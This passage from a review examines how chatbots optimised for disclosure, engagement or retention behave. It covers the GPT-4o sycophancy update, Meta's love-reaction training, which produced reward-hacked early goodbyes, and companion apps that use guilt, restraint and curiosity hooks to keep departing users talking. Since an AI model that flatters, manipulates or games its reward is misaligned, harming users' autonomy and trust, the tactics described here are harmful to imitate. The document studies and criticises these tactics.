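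Rewarding a chatbot for truthful answers can teach it a less visible tactic, which is to make people less wary. Some of Zhan and colleagues' participants gave false names or vague answers to protect themselves when a chatbot asked for too much. A chatbot can get fewer false answers by giving people less to fear, for example by asking only for what it needs, or by reducing their caution while it collects the same data. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. To train on such a score, developers might need only a sample of respondents whose records they already hold.

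### A conversation against a web form

Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 new people a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 12 (24%) disclosed anything, and the three who completed the whole form all gave false information. By comparison, with the largest model, 93% of people disclosed something to the reciprocal chatbot and 97.5% to the benefit-first one.

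The conversations also produced much more detail than the form, where the optional open question drew answers such as "I like country music". When someone asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, it asked how the couple had met. The answer was that they had been 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the relationship.

However, the form made refusal unusually easy because it said every item was optional and had a button for continuing without giving any information. The chatbots had no such button and kept asking, so people had to refuse repeatedly. The researchers also recruited the form group separately and compared it with the two chatbots that had collected the most. The gap of about 70 percentage points therefore can't be due to conversation alone, and some of it may reflect how many people decline when they can do so with one click.

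### AI interviewers in surveys

Most organisations that use AI interviewers want people's opinions rather than their credit card numbers. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked 2,243 Americans about immigration and tariffs. Some only ticked boxes, others also answered a fixed question about why they held their view, and the rest talked to an AI interviewer. The AI was told to ask up to three neutral follow-up questions on each topic, and it did not try to confide in people.

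The AI interviewer drew 70 more words about immigration and 57 more about tariffs than the fixed question did, more than doubling the length of the answers. People also gave an average of 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more for those on tariffs, so the longer answers contained more substance.

The median survey lasted just under 7 minutes with tick boxes alone and 14.5 minutes when the AI interview came first. Everyone received $3, so the median hourly rate fell from $25.90 to $12.41. Satisfaction fell by an estimated 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the people the AI interviewed, 470 left positive comments and 126 criticised it. Satisfaction may have held up because some people enjoyed the novelty and because experienced survey-takers may be used to uneven pay.

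These figures give a rough idea of how large a penalty for respondents' time would have to be. Compared with the fixed question, the AI interviewer gained about 1.4 more reasons over the two topics and took 3.5 to 6 minutes longer, depending on when it appeared. That is roughly 0.25 to 0.4 reasons per extra minute. A researcher who valued a minute of respondents' time more than that gain should have used the fixed question.

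The interview also changed some people's opinions. Those who talked to the AI before ticking a box were more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, but their opinions on tariffs didn't change. People who ticked a box first and then explained their answer to the AI were more likely than the tick-box group to change it when asked again later, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. On average, their answers became slightly more extreme. The fixed question had a similar but smaller and less certain effect, so the change may come from explaining an opinion rather than from talking to an AI. Either way, a system rewarded for fuller answers could influence the opinions it is supposed to measure.

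Comparisons with human interviewers are much smaller. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared five interviews by GPT-4 with six by students, using the same questions about politics. Answers averaged 52 words with the AI and 33 with the students, and independent coders rated their quality as similar overall. But respondents found the AI interviews less interesting and were less keen to do another. With only 11 interviews, these differences are only suggestive. The students were also beginners who had just had a ten-minute lesson, and most respondents typed at least some of their answers to the AI but spoke to the students.

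In another small study, *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice model from mid-2025 interviewed 15 students about their use of AI. Five said they felt more at ease or more willing to share because no one was watching or judging them. Others put in less effort, and one said there was no need to "delve deeper" for a bot. This wasn't reflected in the length of their answers. The median was 18.4 words with the bot and 18.6 in a later conversation with a human researcher, though the two conversations covered different topics.

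The bot's own behaviour probably contributed to the shallow answers. Only 5% of its turns asked for an example or more detail, while 27% were bare acknowledgements. Participants found repeated remarks such as "wow, that's interesting" hollow, and these seem to have done little for rapport. They felt that the bot was listening when it restated what they had said. A newer model might behave better, and a reward for detail would probably teach it to ask more follow-up questions.

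### Telling a chatbot too much

Researchers can let people edit the transcript of a conversation to find out whether they said more than they wanted to. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group could edit their answers freely. A second group could also do this, but an AI highlighted identifying details and offered to replace each one with a label or something vaguer, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". A third group couldn't edit anything.

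People with AI help removed 41% of the identifying details. Those who edited freely ended up with 2.6% more than they started with, because some added to their answers. Both groups felt similarly in control of their privacy, so people's sense of control was a poor measure of how much they had disclosed. Ratings of the answers' relevance, clarity and specificity didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the details people removed added little to the research.

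Li, Xiao and Li conclude that people overshare because they aren't aware of the risk and tend to leave things as they are. That is plausible, but a highlighted suggestion with a button beside it also encourages people to click, so some may have removed details they hadn't minded sharing. The chatbot had also asked about education and current jobs, so naming a school or an employer wasn't necessarily oversharing. The experiment is better evidence that interviewers keep identifying details they don't need than that friendly chatbots trick people into revealing them.

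### When rapport is acceptable in a machine

Few people object when a human interviewer makes small talk about someone's journey before asking about their divorce, and this often helps respondents by making a difficult conversation easier. If the words and their effect are the same, it seems arbitrary to forbid a machine from saying them. A bot can even be kinder in some respects. One of Zhang, Kim and colleagues' participants, who spoke English as a second language, liked that the bot never seemed confused.

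Unlike a person, a machine has to invent what it shares. In Liang, Shi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot said that good films relaxed it after a long day's work, although it had no working day. A person who confides a real disappointment takes a small risk, which is part of what makes the exchange fair. The same objection applies to human interviewers who feign interest.

Cassell and Bickmore recognised early on that a system can show signs of trustworthiness without deserving trust. They wrote that "your morals can really be your only guide" in building technology that is actually trustworthy. Their advice on greetings and small talk was addressed to designers whose technology already does what it promises, but other designers can use the same tactics, as the reciprocal chatbot shows.

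Optimisation is a more important difference between chatbots and human interviewers than sincerity. A human interviewer learns from training and a limited number of conversations, and can usually see when someone is upset. A developer can adjust a chatbot's small talk over thousands of interviews using a score that ignores whether anyone was upset. Rules for machines should therefore cover what developers reward and what happens to the answers, as well as how friendly the system sounds. *Am I Asking It Properly?* (2020) made a similar proposal, to evaluate interview chatbots on whether they get good answers without breaking ethical rules.

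Respondents should know who will receive their answers, what the answers are for, and why the system may chat first. Zhang, Kim and colleagues also recommend explaining why a bot is conducting the interview, since some participants thought it meant the organisation hadn't cared enough to send a person. A useful test of a tactic is whether it still works once people know its purpose. Zhan and colleagues withheld their purpose from participants because knowing it would have severely biased their behaviour. A chatbot that depends on such ignorance in ordinary use doesn't have meaningful consent.

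Consent at the start isn't enough, though, because people can't foresee what they will say. Consent afterwards has problems too. In Li, Xiao and Li's study, everyone who could edit their transcript agreed later to give the researchers the original as well, even though refusing wouldn't have reduced their pay. They may have trusted the researchers, or just agreed to one more request at the end of a long task.

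Each question should serve the purpose that respondents agreed to. Their impression of relevance isn't a sufficient check, because participants found the reciprocal chatbot's questions relevant while it was collecting data for someone else. "How did you meet?" fits into a conversation about a honeymoon, but a chatbot can recommend a beach without the answer. Small talk falls outside the purpose of a survey almost by definition, so developers could allow it on condition that they neither store the answers nor use them to profile the respondent. That would limit what the system could gain from chatting, though it wouldn't remove the incentive to chat.

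When someone refuses to answer, an interviewer should drop that line of questioning. It should also always show a button for skipping questions, since people often keep their discomfort to themselves. It could limit small talk to one exchange, tell people how much longer the interview will take, and let them remove details before anyone reads the transcript.

Researchers would probably collect less data under these rules, since the skip button on Zhan and colleagues' form may be one reason so few people filled it in. But much of the benefit of AI interviewing doesn't depend on the disputed tactics. Austin and colleagues' interviewer more than doubled the length of people's answers by asking relevant follow-up questions, without making small talk about its day. The difficult cases are interviews about painful subjects, where some people won't talk until they feel at ease. Rapport is most useful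 in these interviews, but they are also where people most need to know, before they relax, who will read their answers.

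## Commercial chatbots trained on users' behaviour

Few researchers can afford to train a chatbot on real users' reactions, but companies with popular products record those reactions every day. Since 2023, Chai Research, OpenAI, Meta and Slingshot AI have each published accounts of using such reactions to pick replies, train models or choose between versions. These accounts cover far more people than any laboratory experiment. But the companies decided what to measure and publish, and they measured use and approval much more closely than benefit to users.

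### Choosing the reply that keeps people typing

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or figures from fiction. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe an early attempt to make those characters hold people's interest. They trained GPT-J, a small language model, further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then trained an even smaller reward model to predict how users would react to a candidate reply. At each turn, the app sent whichever of four candidates the reward model scored highest. Pang and colleagues used the same best-of-N procedure with BlenderBot, but Chai sent the selected replies to its users.

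The reward model learned from 50 million partial conversations without hand labelling. One version counted a reply as good if the user sent another message, and a second if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. A third required both.

Irvine and colleagues used A/B tests to compare the chatbot with and without a reward model. They measured conversation length as the average number of messages a user sent per session, usually over about twelve hours. For retention, they assigned at least 10,000 new users to each group and counted how many were still using the app on day 30. The best set-up lengthened conversations by up to 70%, and the largest gain in retention was 30.3%. These gains are relative, so a 30% gain would raise a hypothetical day-30 retention rate of 10% to 13%.

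The paper's abstract attributes the higher retention to the longer conversations. But the two headline figures come from separate tests, and the thirty-day test doesn't fit that explanation well.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in replies users asked to redo | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
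| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12% and 25% is probably real, but the gap between 25% and 30% may not be. All three reward models reduced rejected replies by about the same amount, so that reduction probably doesn't explain the second model's effect on retention. Irvine and colleagues don't analyse what the selected replies said, so the returning users might have been getting better stories, more questions or more flattery.

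Some of the team's smaller tests suggest that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. Users could rate replies from one to four stars, and 84% of ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but one that predicted whether it would get four had no clear effect. Delaying every reply by one second made conversations 3% shorter, so their length also depends on factors unrelated to what the chatbot says.

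Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, more than twice the effect of making the reward model ten times larger. A company with more users can therefore learn more about what keeps them typing. The chatbot in this test was primitive by today's standards.

### The thumbs-up signal and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April it had recognised the problem and changed the chatbot's standing instructions, and on 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about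 a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal but two points higher on predicted thumbs up. If thumbs up have 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher, so training favours it even though its score on the main signal is still one point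 lower.

OpenAI's update is the best-known case of a commercial chatbot becoming more sycophantic after training on users' approval, and it resembles what Williams and colleagues had found with simulated users. But it wasn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and added newer data, and OpenAI published no comparison between versions trained with and without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

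OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations didn't include one for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reactions, which it later described as the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

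Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported more about that decision in the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that the update, known internally as HH, had stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. According to the article, OpenAI put the metrics ahead of the team's concerns. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, but it is consistent with OpenAI's own account, which lists "usage patterns" among the A/B measures without giving the results.

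In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If the four employees are right, people were already coming back more often to the flattering version, so judging it by next-day returns would not have stopped the release. A measure taken over several months might have stopped it if people tire of flattery, but OpenAI didn't run the update long enough to find out.

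A version that did very well in testing drew loud complaints within days of its release. One user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal and was told that the idea had potential. Most users may have slightly preferred the new version while a minority strongly disliked it. People also don't know when they are in an A/B test, but after the release they could compare their experiences.

The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was among the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. They also report that in October 2025, after OpenAI had moved to a less validating model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users and shared a memo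 with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Love reactions and early goodbyes

Meta trained its general assistant, Meta AI, on another sign of approval, the heart or "love reaction" that users can add by holding a finger on a reply. Users do this for only about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on love reactions.

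| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in love reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' judgements, and the love reactions come from an A/B test with about a million prompts per version. A million replies from the baseline would get about 1,000 love reactions, compared with 1,097 from the moderate version and 1,280 from the aggressive one. The aggressive version's gain is clear, but the moderate version's could be anywhere from about 7 to 187 extra love reactions. That range is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, and one enthusiastic user can give many love reactions.

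The chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also became quicker to end conversations. Both versions trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and again after each of the next few messages. When another user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting.

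The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. For example, a user might thank the chatbot for its help, then tap the heart on its reply wishing her a lovely evening. The earlier help pleased her, but the heart is attached to the farewell. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average reply. The reward model learned this association, so training produced farewells even for people who didn't intend to leave. Each reply was scored by its own chance of a heart, which did not penalise the chatbot for cutting a conversation short. A reward for getting another message from the user would have penalised these goodbyes.

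Han and colleagues at Meta chose love reactions partly because these reactions were more strongly linked to retention than thumbs up or thumbs down were. But this link doesn't mean that a chatbot that draws more love reactions makes people stay. The researchers don't report whether retention rose or fell in their published A/B results.

The warmer tone is more relevant to concerns about exploiting users' attention than the premature goodbyes, which are reward hacking but hardly exploitative. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be more open to emotional influence. The love reward model poorly distinguished true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because users dislike being refused. Safety scores also fell in both versions. Putting more weight on love reactions left training less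 room to improve anything else.

Han and colleagues classify the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat its goodbyes. Yet its use of "bye" had almost tripled, from seven to twenty per thousand replies, and its follow-up questions had fallen as much as the aggressive version's. A reviewer reading a few dozen conversations would easily miss the increase in goodbyes. One remedy the team suggests is to reward predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, so that a reply can't make up for being unhelpful by being charming.

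### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta also lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the model behind them through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, the first seven before the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was to improve two engagement metrics, breadth and depth.

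*Engagement breadth* is the share of days in the test period on which a user engages with the product at all, averaged over everyone in the group. *Engagement depth* is a user's total engagement over the period, averaged only over people who engaged at least once. The report doesn't define total engagement exactly but gives messages sent as an example. Suppose a test lasts a week and a group has three users. Ana chats every day and sends 70 messages, Ben chats on one day and sends 10, and Cleo never opens the app. Breadth is (7 + 1 + 0)/21, or about 38%, and depth is (70 + 10)/2, or 40 messages.

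Depth can rise without anyone chatting more. If a new version makes Ben stop chatting, depth rises to 70 because only Ana is left in the average, while breadth falls to 33%. The two numbers therefore need to be read together.

Meta's main training signal came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies, rather than on user behaviour. Meta also trained models to predict user behaviour, including whether users would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs up. It used those two predictions only to help select replies for the training data. Users also influenced the process through the conversations Meta sampled for training and through a seven-day A/B test of each new version, which typically gave each version 10% of users.

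Nie and colleagues decided against training directly on predicted user reactions because the chatbot could exploit them too easily. People tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so the signal has the same bias as love reactions. They also rarely give one to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and instead reward the answer that follows. A chatbot trained on thumbs up would therefore learn to give a long answer when it should ask what the user meant. The annotators' judgements avoid some of these problems, but they are still a proxy for engagement rather than benefit, because the annotators were asked which reply was more engaging.

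### The failure of version 12

Each public version produced these changes compared with the version in use at the time. The last two columns show how often the reward model rated the new version's replies higher than the old one's, where 50% means no difference.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred in users' conversations | Preferred in internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
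| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Version 13 had the largest gain in depth, at 19.4%, and version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, at 8.8%. Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions, including version 8, improved on both measures. But version 8's breadth fell slightly, although neither of its changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

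In users' conversations, version 12's replies won 70.7% of comparisons scored by the reward model, more than any other version's. In conversations from internal testing, they won only 43.7%. When real users tried version 12, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%, a drop just large enough to be statistically significant. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards unusual replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Any learned score carries this risk, because it is accurate for replies like those it was trained on, and optimising a chatbot harder for the score moves its replies further from those examples.

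Meta then began watching for large gaps between the two win rates and set a limit of 65%, with 60% as the ideal. According to the report, later versions stayed within the limit, but version 14 won 68.1% of comparisons in users' conversations and still produced the best gain in breadth. Version 11, released before the rule, was also above the limit and did very well. The gap between the win rates looks like a better warning than the limit, since no other version came close to version 12's 27-point gap, but this is based on only one failure.

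This mistake came to light because users chatted less, which supports the view that engagement can help correct a bad product. But these safeguards protect Meta from a chatbot that a reward model wrongly rates as engaging. If a manipulative chatbot really did keep people talking, the two scores could agree and the chatbot would pass the A/B test.

Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' welfare, such as whether people felt less lonely, slept worse, or were glad afterwards that they had spent time with the chatbot. They do mention well-being as one focus of the product, and they describe safety filters, human review and adversarial testing before release. They also track refusals, lecturing, positive tone, emojis and many other features of the chatbot's replies.

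### Selecting for return visits in a mental-health app

Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, comes closer to direct optimisation for retention. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe how Slingshot AI repeatedly rewrote Ash's system prompt, the standing instructions for how it talks to people. In each round, a group of AI agents analysed thousands of recent conversations for patterns linked to whether users came back the next day, then drafted up to three new prompts. Clinicians reviewed the drafts, and the company tested them on users for about 48 hours. It then adopted the prompt that most increased the share of users who came back the next day, or kept the old one if none did better.

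Before comparing retention, the company rejected any prompt that did worse on its tests for safety or sycophancy. This is an advance on OpenAI's release process in April 2025, which had no sycophancy test, but it covers only the problems that the tests can detect.

After eight rounds, the measured gains compounded to 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues point out that this overstates the improvement, because choosing the best result in each round favours results inflated by chance. Suppose three new prompts have no effect, and each measurement has a random error of about 3% (one standard deviation). The best of the three will appear to improve retention by about 2.5% on average. Over eight rounds, this would compound to an apparent gain of more than 20%. After correcting for this bias, they estimate a true gain of 13.2%. Only two of the eight rounds gave a clear result individually, but the combined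 gain is statistically distinguishable from zero.

This shows that a company can steer a chatbot towards retention without changing the underlying model, using tests that are each too noisy to prove much. A tactic that few people would notice in one round could build up over many rounds in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues defend next-day retention as an adequate stand-in for clinical benefit. They argue that symptom questionnaires are a burden, that many people drop out before completing them, and that nobody can benefit from a support app they have abandoned. They also cite research on Ash in which people who used it more showed more improvement in symptoms of depression. This correlation gives retention some link to health, but people who feel helped, or who are more determined to get better, may use the app more. It also doesn't show that the extra visits produced by a new prompt help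 users. As with Alberts's exercise app, the metric counts a user who no longer needs Ash as a loss.

### What the A/B tests can't separate

The companies' tests leave little doubt that developers can raise engagement by changing how a chatbot talks, because they assigned users to chatbots at random. If two large groups differ only in which chatbot they talk to, and one group talks for longer, the chatbot is almost certainly the cause.

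The tests provide much less evidence about which change caused the gains, because a new version usually combines new training data, a new reward model and new features, and is compared as a whole with the old one. Meta did isolate the effects of a few changes. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, which accounts for nearly all of that version's gain. In version 10, the chatbot began sending pictures unprompted, and Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of a further 2.1% rise, alongside other improvements. Sending unrequested pictures is a recognisable tactic for holding attention, though it may also just make the chat more fun. The report doesn't identify any comparable behaviour behind the far larger gains in depth in versions 11 and 13.

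Training can spread a habit that earns no direct reward, so a change in a chatbot's replies doesn't show that the change raises engagement. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to cheerful wording, and the emojis came with it. To find out whether a particular tactic raises engagement, a company has to switch that tactic on and off while keeping everything else the same.

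Averages also don't show which users account for a gain. Suppose the average user of a companion app sends 100 messages a week. If a new version leads everyone to send 10 more, depth rises by 10%. It also rises by 10% if 2% of users each send 500 more and the rest don't change. In the first case, the new version might be slightly more entertaining, while in the second it might be increasing use among people who can't stop using it. Companies have the data to distinguish these cases, but Meta's and Chai's reports give only overall changes.

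Most of the tests were short. Chai's test of conversation length lasted about 12 hours, the test of Ash 48 hours, and the test of Meta's characters a week. The exception was Chai's thirty-day test, in which the advantage in retention grew throughout. A feature can attract people for a week because it is new, and a habit that someone comes to regret may take months to form.

Even a year-long test of messages and visits couldn't show whether users benefited, because what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness can also lengthen sessions. They suggest asking people how they feel about the time they have spent, which would work well within an A/B test because random assignment would make the comparison between the two groups fair. The four companies collected ratings of replies and other signs of approval, which help judge whether someone liked a conversation, but they published no randomised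 comparison showing how the conversations affected users' lives.

### Enjoyment and users' choices

Irvine and colleagues see entertainment as the purpose of a social chatbot. People who enjoy a conversation will continue it and come back, so engagement measures whether the chatbot entertains them. Novelists aren't expected to prove that finishing their books makes readers better off, even though many readers stay up too late reading. It would be condescending to assume that an adult who spends an hour a day with a fictional character must have been tricked.

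Users often reward a chatbot for being good, and some of the companies' results support this. While engagement with Meta's characters was rising, the chatbots also refused fewer harmless requests and lectured people less. They got better at staying in the character users had chosen, with violations in Meta's test falling from 26.6% of replies in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Version 12 lost engagement when its replies got worse. In Chai's test, the reward model trained on which replies users rejected retained more users than the one trained on whether they kept typing.

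A novel, however, is the same for every reader and doesn't change when someone is about to put it down. A chatbot character that adapts to each user and improves with every conversation the company records has more ways to keep someone talking who would rather stop. Enjoyment is also a weaker defence of a product like Ash, which people use because they want to feel better, and which many of them hope to stop needing eventually.

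Some choices also reveal more than others about what users want. A user who rejects a reply, picks a character's personality or cancels a subscription has usually thought about it, at least briefly. Sending one more message at one in the morning is weaker evidence of what the user wants. This is a problem for companies because such less considered choices are far more plentiful, and so make better training data. OpenAI's users made both kinds of choice within a few weeks. According to OpenAI employees, users came back more often to the flattering version during testing. After its release, users complained until the company withdrew it.

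## Audits of deployed chatbots

Researchers have audited companion apps and general assistants by opening accounts and recording the chatbots' replies, which anyone can do. An audit can find a tactic that no company has mentioned and measure how often it occurs, but it can't show what the company rewarded, because auditors see only the finished product.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

A user who says goodbye gives a companion app notice that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how popular apps respond. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), about 11% to 20% of users in the study's data explicitly said goodbye when leaving, and on some apps more than half did after longer conversations.

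The team collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. For each reply, they started a new conversation, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and sent a farewell chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now." PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer many characters, so the team picked at random from the popular ones. The paper's abstract describes 1,200 "real farewells", but the researchers supplied the farewells themselves.

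Two people independently sorted the replies and found six manipulative tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming that leaving would hurt the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user would miss | Offering to show a selfie taken that day | 16% |
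| Restraining the user in words | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have counted under more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness, used none in 200 replies, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5%. The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

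These percentages are shares of farewells, not of all conversations. If 15% of conversations end with a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes meet a tactic, a user would encounter one in about every 18 conversations. The tactics also vary in severity. A polite host might say "You're leaving already?" to a guest, but few would grab the guest's arm. The two coders' almost perfect agreement shows that they applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't show that every reply in them deserves to be called manipulative.

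### What keeps people talking after a goodbye

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own companion chatbot, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4. In their main experiment, 1,161 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell chosen from a short menu. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics; the experiment did not test the tactic of ignoring the farewell. People could then leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

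In another experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it and to criticise it to others. The last two columns give these ratings on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Wish to quit the app | Bad word of mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Something to miss | 98 | 3.60 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
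| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Hurt feelings | 42 | 0.93 | 70.0 | 62.1 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. The paper reports increases of up to 14 times, but the figure is this high partly because people sent almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic was the line "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", which is close to a request for a reply. It added about three messages and 82 seconds.

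Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain why people stayed. The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, then tested statistically which feelings helped explain the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain why hinting that people would miss something increased engagement. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words under all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped explain any of the effects. These results are only suggestive, because the researchers controlled which replies people saw, not how they felt.

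A further experiment with 1,160 people gives firmer support. Hinting at one more thing raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

Much of the extra engagement came from people who were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a chatbot used a tactic to keep the user from leaving. In these, 75% of people repeated that they were going, and about 43% replied politely. A system rewarded for getting another message from the user would be rewarded for all of these replies, even when the user was repeating that they were leaving.

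The website told participants when to say goodbye, so the experiment doesn't show how well the tactics work on someone who has decided to leave on their own. A user who badly needs to sleep may be harder to keep than a paid participant with nothing else planned, while someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may be easier.

### The cost to the company

The most aggressive tactics could drive customers away. Trying to restrain users or claiming hurt feelings raised people's wish to quit by 24 to 28 points and their readiness to criticise the app by even more. People were also more inclined to say that the company deserved to be sued. Pressing for an answer did less damage, and suggesting that the user was leaving too soon had little effect on people's wish to quit or to criticise the app.

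Hinting that users would miss something if they left kept them longest and did the company no measurable harm. The tactic may look slightly better than it should, because the neutral reply in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which could have put people off. Participants were also judging an imaginary app after one exchange, and people who meet the same trick every evening may grow tired of it.

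These results suggest that rewarding a companion app for the user's next message would favour every tactic in the experiment. Rewarding it for retention over several months might discourage it from restraining users or acting hurt, if people did quit as they said they would. That reward would do much less to discourage the most effective tactic, hinting that there is one more thing to say.

In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are bad at noticing manipulation when a chatbot plays on their fear of missing out. This differs slightly from the team's own data, in which people on average rated the tactic as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though it didn't make them want to quit. De Freitas (2026), in the talk *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reports that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they see an intent to manipulate.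 Recognising the tactic therefore seems to help people resist it, even if it doesn't put them off the app.

### Benchmarks for general assistants

Companion apps are built to form relationships, but most people use general assistants for practical help. Researchers test these assistants with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with rules for scoring the replies.

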